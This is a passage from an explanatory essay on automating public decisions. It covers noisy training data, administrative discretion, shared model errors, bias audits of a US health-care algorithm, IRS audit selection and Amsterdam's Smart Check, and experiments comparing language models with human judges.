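|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 30% | Type 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 20% of the time | 12% | 24% | Type 0 | 36% | 30% |
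| 40% of the time | 24% | 18% | Type 1 | 42% | 60% |

If the screener's decisions contain no noise, the predictor copies her. With a little noise, automation makes things worse because it removes the lapses that gave some of the better candidates a chance. With more noise, the predictor overcomes her bias and achieves twice the pass rate of a consistently biased screener. It still underrates Type 1, learning a rate only a third higher than Type 0's when the true rate is twice as high.

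The worse the bias, the less noise it takes to correct it. If the pass rates were 90% and 10%, the screener would need to pick Type 1 only a little more than 10% of the time. Cowgill also concludes that experts may provide poor training data because they tend to be consistent, and that engineers who prefer datasets their models fit closely will avoid the noisy ones, where a model could do the most to reduce bias.

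The model makes strong assumptions. The noise must be unrelated to candidates' quality, and the screener must not notice anything useful that the data leave out. If she picked some Type 1 candidates because she spotted real talent, the records would overstate the ability of the other Type 1 candidates. The one-third threshold also comes from counting untested candidates as failures. An engineer who knew who had taken the test could, with enough cases, learn the true pass rates even from the screener who picked Type 1 only 20% of the time. Cowgill offers the model to explain why, in some studies, algorithms trained on past decisions were less biased than the people who made them.

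But the predictor has no noise, so it makes the same choice every time. In the last row of the table, all the new records will be about Type 1 candidates. Suppose a better training course later raises the pass rate of Type 0 candidates to 80%. Nobody will find out, because no Type 0 candidate will take the test. Retraining the predictor on the new records will produce the same choice, just as copying a screener with no noise would.

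Inconsistent officials treat individuals unfairly, but their inconsistency also produces information, which complicates the case for removing noise. The New York bail study depended on the differences between lenient and strict judges. If the city had used one model to decide every case, nobody could have repeated the study in that form.

Institutions can replace accidental variation with deliberate variation. Cowgill points to methods that choose some cases at random to learn from them, and says that they are far more efficient than relying on people's moods. He adds that people sometimes regard deliberate randomisation as taboo or unethical. Whether it is acceptable depends largely on the decision. An immigration court could hardly justify deporting people at random to study the results, but an employer can test a few extra candidates at little cost, and a benefits agency can pick 50 of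 its 1,000 inspections by lot.

### What exceptions tell an agency

Officials also produce information when they depart from a rule on purpose. If 50 caseworkers each waive the household rule for someone who took in a neighbour after the flood, their managers will see that the rule needs an exception. If a program cuts the benefit in all 50 cases, the agency will learn of the problem only if claimants complain.

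In *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines*, Pasquale (2019) describes how the US Social Security Administration introduced a "grid" of preset factors for deciding disability claims. The grid could easily have looked like a first step towards automation, but discretion soon returned because sick and disabled people's circumstances varied so much. In 1999, for example, the agency began letting decision-makers in some states skip the question of whether a claimant could do their old job if there was too little evidence about it, and ask instead whether the claimant could do any other work.

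Pasquale thinks a person must always be responsible for explaining a legal decision in words. He welcomes software that helps officials, for instance by warning them when their decisions start to show bias, but not software that replaces their judgment. He cites *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1947), in which the US Supreme Court allowed agencies to develop the law case by case. The Court reasoned that an agency may meet problems it could not have foreseen, or may not yet know enough about a problem to set a firm rule.

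English law goes further and forbids officials to give up their discretion. If Parliament gives an official a choice, she must not "fetter" it by applying a policy so rigidly that she stops considering the individual case. The leading case is *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology*, which the House of Lords decided in 1970. The ministry could pay grants towards new equipment, but its policy was to refuse them for items costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. It argued that the ministry had no right to bind itself in this way.

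The company lost. Lord Reid said that a department with a great many similar applications may adopt a policy so precise that it amounts to a rule, provided it is always willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. The ministry met this condition because its officials had considered the company's arguments.

By this reasoning, a program could lawfully apply the £25 limit to ordinary applications. The ministry would probably break the law if its online form left no room for an argument, or if nobody who read the argument had the power to depart from the limit. The protection is modest, because officials can listen and still refuse. It also applies only where the law gives them a choice, so it doesn't cover a program that calculates a fixed entitlement. But the ministry can learn even from an argument it rejects, in this case that its policy could exclude a purchase worth millions.

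There is a little evidence on whether such warnings become rarer as governments automate. In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) compared countries from 2016 to 2024 and found that more capable and digitalised governments had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of AI in each country. Niu suggests that these governments absorb failures internally before the public sees them. However, the same pattern would appear if they had fewer failures, and Niu presents the comparison only as a test of whether the idea is plausible.

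van Grunsven (2026), in *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law’s Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress*, is concerned with a less measurable loss. The article argues that modern law aspires to improve people's ability to perceive what matters morally, and that AI in the legal system threatens this aspiration.

Discretion can also hide a bad rule. If the 50 caseworkers quietly leave the neighbours off the form, nobody suffers, but head office doesn't learn about the problem and the rule stays as it is. A program that applied the rule to everyone would cause more hardship and probably more protest. Re and Solow-Niederman expect some reaction of this kind, observing that people often embrace technologies that promise perfect enforcement and then come to appreciate imperfect enforcement. Discretion can improve the rules only if officials record their exceptions and someone reads the records.

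### One error in every office

Crootof points out that a human judge's mistakes affect only the people who come before that judge, whereas an agency that uses an AI judge everywhere spreads its errors everywhere. Someone deliberately interfering with a shared system could likewise control every court that uses it by hacking it, while bribing a judge influences only one court.

Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of applicants who would repay. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all five refuse such an applicant is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If all five use the same model and cut-off, the chance is 1 in 10. No lender has become less accurate, so an auditor who examined them one at a time would not detect the problem.

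A person who needs a state benefit can usually apply to only one agency, and if it refuses, their second chance is an appeal. If the appeal officer runs the same file through the same model, the answer will probably be the same.

Human errors are not fully independent either. Volokh observes that many judges' prejudices are systemic. If every loan officer in town distrusts applicants from one neighbourhood, applying to five lenders does not give those applicants five separate chances. Also, when an error is shared, one repair can help everyone affected, as with the Robodebt refunds.

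Rare errors are harder to detect. If a fault affects one applicant in 5,000, an office that handles 5,000 applications a year will see it about once a year and may attribute it to bad luck. A vendor that supplies 200 such offices could see about 200 cases a year, but only if the offices pass on their complaints and the vendor looks for a pattern.

### Whether people entrench rules less

Defenders of automation can reply that people are even harder to change. A programmer can alter a cut-off in minutes, whereas ten years passed between the Second Circuit's sentencing experiment and the law that provided for guidelines, and even remaking the asylum bench took many months. To keep AI judges from falling behind public attitudes, Volokh proposes replacing them every three years, which nobody could do with tenured judges.

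Human institutions don't reliably abandon bad rules either. In 1986, Congress set the same five-year minimum sentence for dealing in 5 grams of crack cocaine as for 500 grams of powder cocaine. Crootof cites this disparity as an example of systemic unfairness that occasional human overrides would not cure. But Congress wrote that law and human judges applied it. The ratio stayed at 100 to 1 until 2010, when Congress reduced it to 18 to 1. Dutch judges were similarly slow to reject harsh demands for repayment of childcare benefit.

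These examples weaken any claim that rules evolve naturally as long as people apply them, but they are compatible with Crootof's view that the common law already has a conservative tendency and that software would add to it. Nobody has measured how much software adds. To find out, researchers would need to compare how long similar bad rules last in offices with and without automation.

Another reply is that a written rule gives people something to argue about. A city that published its ticketing software would reveal whether it fines drivers for going four miles per hour over the limit, and residents could object. A police force can follow an unwritten habit for decades without anyone having to defend it. In Colorado, Citron could criticise the question about being a "beggar" because it appeared on a screen.

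This works well for coded rules that an agency publishes, but less well for a trained predictor, which may combine hundreds of inputs without any written rule that a resident could dispute. Re and Solow-Niederman accept that using AI might make bias easier to see and correct. But they think critics would need new skills, and they note that critics and companies have already argued over which statistic should count as proof of fairness. The agency can keep using the system during such disputes.

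### Who would make the change

Much of this disagreement comes from confusing how easily a system can be changed with whether anyone will change it. Ease of change depends on the system's design, its documentation and the contract with its supplier, but the decision to change it depends on what the people in charge want and what they stand to lose. Colorado's slow repair of its cancer rule and Michigan's long use of MiDAS had more to do with officials' willingness to act than with the difficulty of reprogramming.

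When a system is easy to change, people can even feel less pressure to change it. Re and Solow-Niederman argue that promises to improve a system later satisfy critics and help developers sell it early. Once an agency depends on the system, withdrawing it is hard, and the developer has little reason to keep those promises.

A government can also use an easily changed system to make things worse. If a single model decided asylum cases, for example, no caseworker would be in a position to refuse to carry out a harmful change.

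Several proposals therefore aim to force officials to reconsider a system. Crootof suggests compulsory updates, some form of planned obsolescence and a dedicated budget for both. Re and Solow-Niederman discuss sunset clauses, which end the use of a system on a set date, together with measures of success that the agency must choose in advance. Officials could otherwise keep an old system by doing nothing, but under a sunset clause they lose it unless they can persuade someone that it still works.

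## Whether testing finds bias and repair removes it

A sunset clause or a compulsory update helps only if someone can find and fix a system's faults. Researchers have observed both steps, at least in part, in an American health-care algorithm, the US tax agency's selection of taxpayers to audit, and a welfare model in Amsterdam.

### A health-care algorithm that predicted spending

Hospitals and insurers in the United States use software to pick patients for extra help, such as a nurse who coordinates their treatment. In a 2019 paper in *Science*, Ziad Obermeyer, Sendhil Mullainathan and two co-authors studied one widely used product, the one Mullainathan compared with his CV experiment. They had the software's scores, medical records and costs for about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients at a large academic hospital.

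At the score where the hospital automatically considered patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8. This gap arose because the software predicted how much each patient would cost, as a stand-in for how ill they would be. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so an auditor who checked only whether it predicted costs accurately would have passed it.

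Black patients made up 17.7% of the patients the software selected automatically. The researchers calculated that this share would have been 46.5% if equally ill patients had an equal chance of selection.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers on a new objective that combined health with cost. Black patients had been sicker than white patients with the same score, and the new objective reduced that gap by 84% without changing the inputs.

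That is a large improvement for a change to one component, but the figure comes from past records. The study did not follow patients into the programme after the change, and Mullainathan's column also stops at the prototypes. (Recorded diagnoses are an imperfect measure of illness too, since they miss people who rarely see a doctor.)

### A racial gap in tax audits

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else, even though it does not ask taxpayers their race. The researchers, who included economists at the IRS and the Treasury, had data on about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and 780,000 audits. A matched-pair test on race could not have found the gap, because a tax return has no entry for race that a tester could change.

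The researchers had to estimate race from the first name, surname and neighbourhood on each return. Their method multiplies the evidence from the three:

odds of being Black = starting odds × first-name ratio × surname ratio × neighbourhood ratio

Each ratio is how common the name or neighbourhood is among Black people, divided by how common it is among others. About 12% of Americans are Black, so the starting odds that someone is Black are 0.12 / 0.88, or 0.136. Suppose a man's first name is twice as common among Black people, his surname three times and his neighbourhood five times. His odds are 0.136 × 2 × 3 × 5 = 4.1, which is a probability of about 80%. Multiplying the ratios is valid only if names and neighbourhoods are unrelated among people of the same race. Elzayn and colleagues accept that this is probably untrue, but they got similar results from neighbourhoods alone.

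They then calculated audit rates in two ways. In the first, they counted the man as 0.8 of a Black taxpayer and 0.2 of a non-Black one. This gave audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for non-Black taxpayers, a ratio of 2.9, but it tends to understate the difference because it blurs the groups together. In the second, they fitted a straight line to audit rates against the probability that a taxpayer is Black and compared its two ends, which gave a ratio of 4.7. This method tends to overstate the difference if the names and neighbourhoods that suggest a taxpayer is Black are also associated with poverty.

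The researchers matched 2.5 million tax records to voter registrations in North Carolina, where most voters state their race, and found that the errors did run in these directions. The true ratio therefore probably lies between the two estimates.

Most of the gap was among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment through the tax system to workers on low and middle incomes. The IRS audited Black claimants at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of other claimants. Differences in unpaid tax do not explain this, because the IRS audited Black claimants more often than others who had underreported similar amounts. An audit can be serious for these families because the IRS typically freezes their refund until the audit ends.

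### What the IRS chose to look for

The two main ways a claimant can underpay are claiming a credit she is not entitled to, for instance for a child who lives mostly with someone else, and hiding income. The IRS's main program for selecting EITC returns looked for the first kind of error.

To find out how much this mattered, Elzayn and colleagues needed to know who had underpaid, including people the IRS would never have selected. They used nearly 72,000 research audits, for which the IRS picks taxpayers at random and checks almost every line of the return. They trained two models on the claimants in this sample, one to predict overclaimed credits and the other to predict all unpaid tax, and used each to select 1.45% of claimants, the share the IRS actually audited.

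| Basis for choosing whom to audit | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| The IRS's actual selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Predicted unpaid tax of all kinds | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| True unpaid tax, if the IRS could know it in advance | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The model built to find overclaimed credits came close to the IRS's actual choices. The IRS's system is confidential, so the resemblance is indirect evidence of how it works, but it agrees with what the government has published about the program's purpose.

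The new objective reverses the gap because Black claimants and other claimants tend to make different kinds of error. Black claimants more often break the rules about which children they may claim. One likely reason is that fewer Black parents are married, and someone who helps support an unmarried partner's child generally can't claim for that child. But the people who owe the most hide so much business income that they appear poor enough for the credit, and they are disproportionately not Black. They can owe more because a wrongly claimed credit can't exceed its maximum, which was $6,143 for the EITC in 2014, while there is no limit on the income someone can hide.

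Neither objective treats the groups equally. Under the second, the simulated system audits non-Black claimants nearly four times as often as Black claimants. That gap is wider than it would be if the system knew exactly how much each claimant owed. To choose between the objectives, the government must decide which kind of underpayment it most wants to stop.

The choice also affects the budget. An EITC audit costs the IRS about $370 if the return has substantial business income and about $23 if it doesn't. With the new objective, the share of audited returns with substantial business income would rise from 3% to 93%, and the average cost of an audit would rise from about $33 to about $345. The average underpayment found would rise from $5,952 to $10,164, which far exceeds the extra cost. But business audits need more experienced staff, so the IRS might have to do fewer audits at first.

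### Whether the IRS changed course

The IRS commissioner acknowledged the disparity in May 2023. By then the agency had been using its Dependent Database, the program that makes most EITC audit selections, for over twenty years. GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024) found that the IRS reviewed the program regularly but did not comprehensively check its data and assumptions for unintended bias. Some of the program's risk scores varied by sex, and the IRS had not updated them since 2001.

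GAO also noticed a flaw in how the IRS measured success. The IRS wants few audits to end without a change to the tax bill, but it counts an audit as a change if the taxpayer doesn't answer the letter. IRS officials told GAO that Black taxpayers are more likely not to answer. Since the IRS plans new audits partly from past results, it could end up selecting people who tend not to reply, much as the agency with two districts kept returning to North. The IRS accepted all six of GAO's recommendations, but all were still open when GAO recorded the IRS's progress in January 2025.

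The IRS did make changes, according to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by its inspector general, TIGTA. The agency introduced a new scoring model in 2024 and planned two pilots of machine-learning models. One pilot began that August and tests Elzayn and colleagues' finding by looking at the business expenses of people who claim the EITC or similar credits. The IRS also filled in many missing Social Security numbers for parents, which it uses to check who a child's parents are. More numbers are still missing for Black and Hispanic fathers than for white fathers.

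The Treasury Department's *Letter from the Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024) describes another change. The IRS used to take a fixed number of returns from some categories, although early filers differ from late filers. It now adjusts its selection to find the most productive cases.

The most visible change was a drop in the number of audits. The division that handles most EITC audits started 183,607 of them in fiscal year 2023 and 86,521 in 2024, a fall of 53%. This spared many families an audit but did not necessarily make selection fairer. If an agency audits 30 in every 1,000 Black claimants and 10 in every 1,000 others, and then halves both rates, it still audits Black claimants three times as often.

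TIGTA could not report whether the disparity had shrunk. The IRS was waiting for most of the new audits to close before estimating the race of the people it had selected, and it had set no target for reducing the disparity. The IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of its selections every year.

The IRS has since lost some of the people who would do this. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that staff cuts had left the agency without enough skilled employees to support or develop AI tools. The research and statistics group, which estimates taxpayers' race, lost 63 AI-related staff, according to MeriTalk. The IRS also opened over 120,000 fewer audits of all kinds in 2025 than in 2024, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows*. A further fall in EITC audits could therefore reflect a shortage of auditors, in which case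 outsiders could not use it to judge whether the new model is fairer.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019, its officials wanted to avoid the failures of earlier Dutch systems. A caseworker reads each welfare application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. Smart Check would take over the caseworker's screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people while finding more errors, and projected savings of €2.4 million a year, according to the Pulitzer Center.

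The model used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file. Its designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies for them, such as postcodes. They trained it on 3,400 past investigations. They chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that adds up separate contributions from the inputs, so that a reader can see what raised or lowered a score. Applications that scored above 0.56 would go to investigators.

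Unlike Rotterdam, Amsterdam immediately gave journalists at Lighthouse Reports its code and documents. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists sent their tests to officials, who ran them on the real data and returned the totals. Lighthouse Reports says in *The Limits of Ethical AI* that, to its knowledge, this arrangement was the first of its kind. But the journalists had to trust the city's numbers, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. The journalists saw no sign that anyone had altered the figures.

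In 2022, the city ran the first version on about eleven months of recent applications. Experts then reinvestigated the flagged applications, without any consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants of non-Western nationality as those of Western nationality, and it wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. Nationality was not an input, and the designers could see how much each input contributed to every score, but they discovered the bias only by comparing the model's results with the investigators' findings.

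The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do before automating. The caseworkers erred in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

### Why the city had to choose a measure

The first version appears biased against non-Dutch applicants by one measure and slightly biased against Dutch applicants by another. Out of every 1,000 applicants in each group, it flagged 346 Dutch applicants, of whom 137 had nothing seriously wrong, and 530 non-Dutch applicants, of whom 177 had nothing seriously wrong. Among all applicants with nothing seriously wrong, it flagged 26% of the Dutch and 44% of the non-Dutch, so it was much harder on non-Dutch people whose applications were in order. But 67% of its flags on non-Dutch applicants were correct, compared with 60% on Dutch applicants, which taken alone might suggest that the model was slightly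 too suspicious of the Dutch.

Both results are possible because the investigators found different rates of error in the two groups. The figures imply that about 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the non-Dutch ones deserved investigation. (These rates depend on the investigators' judgment, which the city admitted was partly subjective.)

A simpler example shows why the measures conflict. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 applicants, and 400 applications from Group A and 200 from Group B contain serious errors. The table gives three ways a system might treat them.

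| What is equal | Group | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Wrongful flag rate | Share of flags correct | Share of errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful flag rate | A | 280 | 60 | 10% | 82% | 70% |
| | B | 140 | 80 | 10% | 64% | 70% |
| Share of flags correct | A | 280 | 60 | 10% | 82% | 70% |
| | B | 100 | 22 | 3% | 82% | 50% |
| Both | A | 105 | 60 | 10% | 64% | 26% |
| | B | 140 | 80 | 10% | 64% | 70% |

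In the first version, the system finds 70% of errors in both groups and, in each group, wrongly flags 10% of people whose applications are in order. A flag is still less reliable in Group B, because that group has fewer errors to find and more people to flag by mistake. In the second version, the agency flags fewer people in Group B until a flag there is as reliable as in Group A. Among people whose applications are in order, those in Group A are then over three times as likely to face an investigation as those in Group B.

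The third version makes both measures equal, but only by missing three-quarters of the errors in Group A. Raising the cut-off for Group A wouldn't achieve this, because it would remove wrong flags along with correct ones. The agency would have to deliberately make the system worse at telling correct flags from wrong ones. It couldn't improve the results for Group B enough instead, because with 80 wrong flags there, the system would need 373 correct ones to match Group A's 82%, and Group B has only 200 errors.

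The general relation is

correct flags / wrong flags = (errors / applications in order) × (share of errors found / wrongful flag rate)

If the first fraction on the right differs between the groups and the system performs equally well on both groups, the left side must differ too. There is no conflict if the groups' true error rates are equal or the system makes no mistakes. Lighthouse Reports calls the trade-off mathematically guaranteed. This is right for a system that must also find the same share of errors in each group, but an agency that gives up that condition can equalise the other two, as the third version shows.

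Amsterdam chose another measure, the share of *all* applicants in a group who were wrongly flagged. The first version wrongly flagged 13.7% of Dutch applicants and 17.7% of the others. The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, and it thought the share of flags that were correct had more to do with efficiency.

Its measure also has a drawback. If the city had wrongly flagged exactly 14% of each group, non-Dutch applicants whose applications were in order would still have been more likely to be flagged than Dutch ones. In every hundred applicants from each group, 53 Dutch and 40 non-Dutch applicants had applications in order, so 14 wrongly flagged would be 26% of the former and 35% of the latter. An auditor can calculate all of these figures, but deciding which should be equal requires a view about whom the city owes fairness to: everyone who applies, the people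 whose applications are in order, or the people it investigates.

### How reweighting works

The city tried to remove the bias by reweighting, which makes some past cases count for more than others when the model learns. In the standard version, each case gets the weight

weight = number of such cases expected if group and outcome were unrelated / actual number

Suppose an agency has 1,000 old files, 600 from Western applicants and 400 from non-Western ones, and investigators found problems in half of them.

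| Type of file | Actual number | Expected number | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, problem found | 240 | 300 | 1.25 |
| Western, nothing found | 360 | 300 | 0.83 |
| Non-Western, problem found | 260 | 200 | 0.77 |
| Non-Western, nothing found | 140 | 200 | 1.43 |

With these weights, half of each group's files count as having problems, and the model no longer learns that the groups differ. Amsterdam's adjustments went in the same directions.

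Whether the weights repair the model depends on why the groups differed. If investigators had been too quick to find fault with non-Western applicants, the weights would help correct their mistakes. But if the difference was real, the weights would make the model underestimate fault in one group and overestimate it in the other.

In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) examined the second possibility in 3,000 rounds of simulated data, with medical screening in mind. In one set-up, 13.5% of the minority and 10% of the majority were ill. Reweighting narrowed the gap between the groups' rates of missed cases, but about three-quarters of the narrowing came from missing more cases in the minority. The share of the minority's cases that the model missed rose from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members of the minority. Overall accuracy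 barely changed, so a developer who checked only that figure would not have noticed the harm.

The minority suffered most because reweighting pulls each group's predictions towards the average for everyone, and the larger group mostly determines that average. In one type of model, a decision tree, the two groups had almost equal rates of missed cases before reweighting. Reweighting reversed the small gap between them and widened it to 4.3 points.

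In a welfare check, applicants benefit when the model misses a case and are harmed when it wrongly flags them. By the same logic, reweighting would make the model flag fewer people in the group with more errors and more people in the other, so Dutch applicants in Amsterdam could expect more wrong flags. The comparison is loose, because the simulated models used group membership as an input and Smart Check did not. Ionescu and colleagues note that such repairs may have less predictable effects when a model lacks that input.

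### The repaired model in use

The repair worked on past applications. The model now wrongly flagged nearly equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants, and the city's internal tests suggested it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in reliability between its flags for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew. The model also became relatively harsher on full-time parents, whom the first version had already wrongly flagged more often than other people. Lighthouse Reports found this problem with parents, a group the city had not checked.

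In 2023, the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 new applications over several months. It wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others, the reverse of the first version's errors. It also sent more people to investigators than the caseworkers had, and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation.

The model flagged too many people for investigation because over half of its training files were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers had been flagging only about 7% of people. A higher cut-off would have corrected this. The reversed bias is harder to explain. Reweighting may have overcorrected, or the new applicants may have differed from the old ones.

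Chance may also have played a part. If half of the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men, a rate 22% higher would mean 98 of the women. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in seven. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted perhaps another twelve months of testing, and numbers this small are some reason to think he was right. They are also too small to be firm evidence that the model was fair, and de Koning himself said that the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination.

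Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

Amsterdam had also listed Smart Check in a national register meant to inform the public. The entry, Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, now lists the system as "out of use". It still reports that the city tested the model for bias, and it includes the city's statement from before the pilot that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics. It omits the pilot's results, which showed that the bias had come back.

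### An objection that no bias score could answer

The Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients and advocates who advise the city, had opposed Smart Check long before the pilot. The city first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021, and the council's comments led the designers to use fewer inputs and to drop age. But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so running an algorithm on every applicant was "disproportionate".

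Out of 1,000 applications, about 30 would be fraudulent. A model that flagged 70, roughly the caseworkers' rate, including all 30 fraudulent ones, would still lead to investigations of 40 people who had committed no fraud. Spreading those 40 evenly across nationalities would improve the bias score but would not reduce the number of people wrongly investigated.

The city could reply that it was looking for serious mistakes as well as fraud, and that it already investigated applicants. Over half of those investigations found no wrongdoing, and Smart Check was meant to reduce them. This is a good reply to anyone who prefers the caseworkers, but the council did not defend them. Anke van der Vliet, one of its longest-serving members, said the council had always considered the existing system discriminatory too. The council objected to how readily the city suspected people who asked for help. Hans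 de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, suggested that the city build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

The disagreement was political, and the city's procedures left little opportunity to debate it. Members of the elected city council learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to begin. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, felt that the city was telling them about a decision it had already made.

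### Finding a fault and keeping it fixed

Where researchers got access, they found the bias, even when the system had no input for race or nationality. In each case they also needed a measure of the truth that did not come from the system: patients' illnesses, random tax audits, or new investigations of the same applications. Without the random audits, Elzayn and colleagues could have measured the racial gap but not traced it to the agency's objective. An agency that stops collecting such evidence to save money also loses the means to detect its errors.

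The evidence that repair removes bias is weaker than the evidence that testing finds it. The health-care correction worked on past records, the IRS had no results to report, and Amsterdam's correction failed when new people applied. Testers can study old cases for as long as necessary, but a repair has to work for future applicants, and someone has to keep paying staff to check that it does. Three cases are too few to show that lasting repair is impossible, but they justify testing a corrected system on new cases before calling it fair.

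They also don't show that people are easier to correct. When Amsterdam abandoned Smart Check, it went back to the caseworkers whose bias against women and Dutch nationals it had just measured. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, found this hard to accept because going back was also a decision. The city promised a report on bias among its staff but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

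## Whether language models decide cases impartially

Amsterdam's model could use only the 15 inputs its designers had chosen, whereas a language model reads the whole case file, including anything that might arouse sympathy or prejudice. Since 2025, several research groups have given language models cases that judges or members of the public also decided, often changing one part of the file at a time to see what affects the result.

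### A war-crimes appeal

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) repeated an experiment that the legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn designed for people. In the original, 31 US federal judges decided a simulated appeal based on a case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The case file came in four versions, which portrayed the defendant either sympathetically or unsympathetically and included a lower court decision that either followed precedent or departed from it.

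Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran gave the same case to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Precedent strongly affected its decisions, but sympathy did not. The judges had been strongly affected by sympathy and not by precedent. Law students in the same experiment had decided much as GPT-4o did.

Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o behave more like a judge by telling it to consider sympathy and by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule. Neither approach worked. GPT-4o would acknowledge the sympathetic facts and then dismiss them as legally irrelevant, according to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a blog post that the model Claude drafted and Posner and Saran edited.

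The experiment had only 31 human judges across four versions, so each comparison sets about 15 judges against 16. In groups of that size, a difference of less than about 35 percentage points could easily be due to chance. The experiment is therefore better evidence that sympathy swayed the judges than that precedent did not, because it could have missed a moderate effect of precedent.

### Which state's law applies

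*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) used a more ordinary dispute, in which a driver gives a friend a lift and the friend is hurt in an accident. The decision-maker, acting as a judge in Wyoming or South Dakota, must decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law governs the claim. Under the traditional American rule, the law of the place of the accident applies. Many states have replaced that rule with a standard, under which the law of the state with the closest connection to the dispute applies. The experiment varied whether a rule or a standard applied, where the accident happened and how sympathetic the parties were.

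Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* reports that GPT-5 reached the legally correct result in 100% of cases, while 61 federal judges did so in 52%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors, though some other models did.

A score of 52% does not mean that the judges decided at random, even though a judge who tossed a coin would have been right about half the time, as there were only two possible answers. If every judge had chosen whichever law gave the injured passenger more money, and that law was the correct one in half of the files, they would have agreed completely and still scored 50%. The score shows how often the judges departed from the law, but not whether the cause was carelessness or a shared sense of justice.

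Discretion and error probably both played a part in the judges' decisions. Posner and Saran accept that a judge who departs from the obvious reading of a standard may be using the discretion that the standard allows. But the judges also made errors when applying rules, which allow no such discretion. Posner has also said that some of them got the facts or the law wrong. In a real court, though, they would have had the lawyers' arguments and usually a clerk's memo.

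A perfect score on one kind of question is also weak evidence of how well a model would do the rest of a judge's work. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested language models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes about public contracts. The models averaged 72% for factual correctness and less than 40% for legal reasoning. Judges who read one of the written answers said it would be "disqualified outright" in a real exam. These models were older than GPT-5, but the exam also covered much more than a choice between Kansas and Nebraska.

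### Law or justice, but not both

The two experiments by Posner and Saran tested whether sympathy would distract a decision-maker from the law. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, studied cases in which the legal rule conflicted with justice. In six experiments with short fictional cases and about 50,000 decisions in total, they compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges.

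People gave some weight to both the law and justice, but the models did not. When instructed to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice in both their reasoning and their decisions, and when instructed to decide by what was just, they disregarded the legal rules.

Suppose tenants have 30 days to appeal against an eviction. One tenant appeals a day late because she was in hospital, and another appeals three months late after spending one night in hospital. An official who weighs the deadline against the excuse would probably hear the first appeal and refuse the second. A model that behaved as Katz and Zamir describe would refuse both if its instructions mentioned the law, but if they mentioned justice, it would give the deadline very little weight even in the second tenant's case.

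Whoever writes the instructions therefore has a great deal of power. A human judge also receives instructions, in the form of statutes and an oath, but still balances the two considerations. An agency that wanted one of these models to balance them would have to write a more complicated rule, perhaps one that lists acceptable excuses and how many days each is worth.

Katz and Zamir had slightly more success than Posner and Saran in changing the models' behaviour. Asking the models to consider sympathy for the litigants, or to predict what judges would decide, made them somewhat less formalist, though they remained far more rigid than people. Requiring reasons or supplying precedents had little effect. The finding on precedents seems to conflict with the war-crimes experiment, where precedent mattered a lot. One possible explanation is that the precedents in that experiment largely settled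 what the law was, while another case may add little when the model already has a clear rule.

The models' decisions also varied far less than people's did. Katz and Zamir regard consistency as generally a virtue but discuss its shortcomings too.

### Obedience or blindness

Supporters of automated decisions can interpret the models' formalism as obedience to law, and argue that GPT-4o behaved as judges promise to behave. In their view, a war criminal's conviction should not depend on how likeable he seems in the case file. They could add that judges who are swayed by sympathy are likely to feel more of it for some kinds of people than for others.

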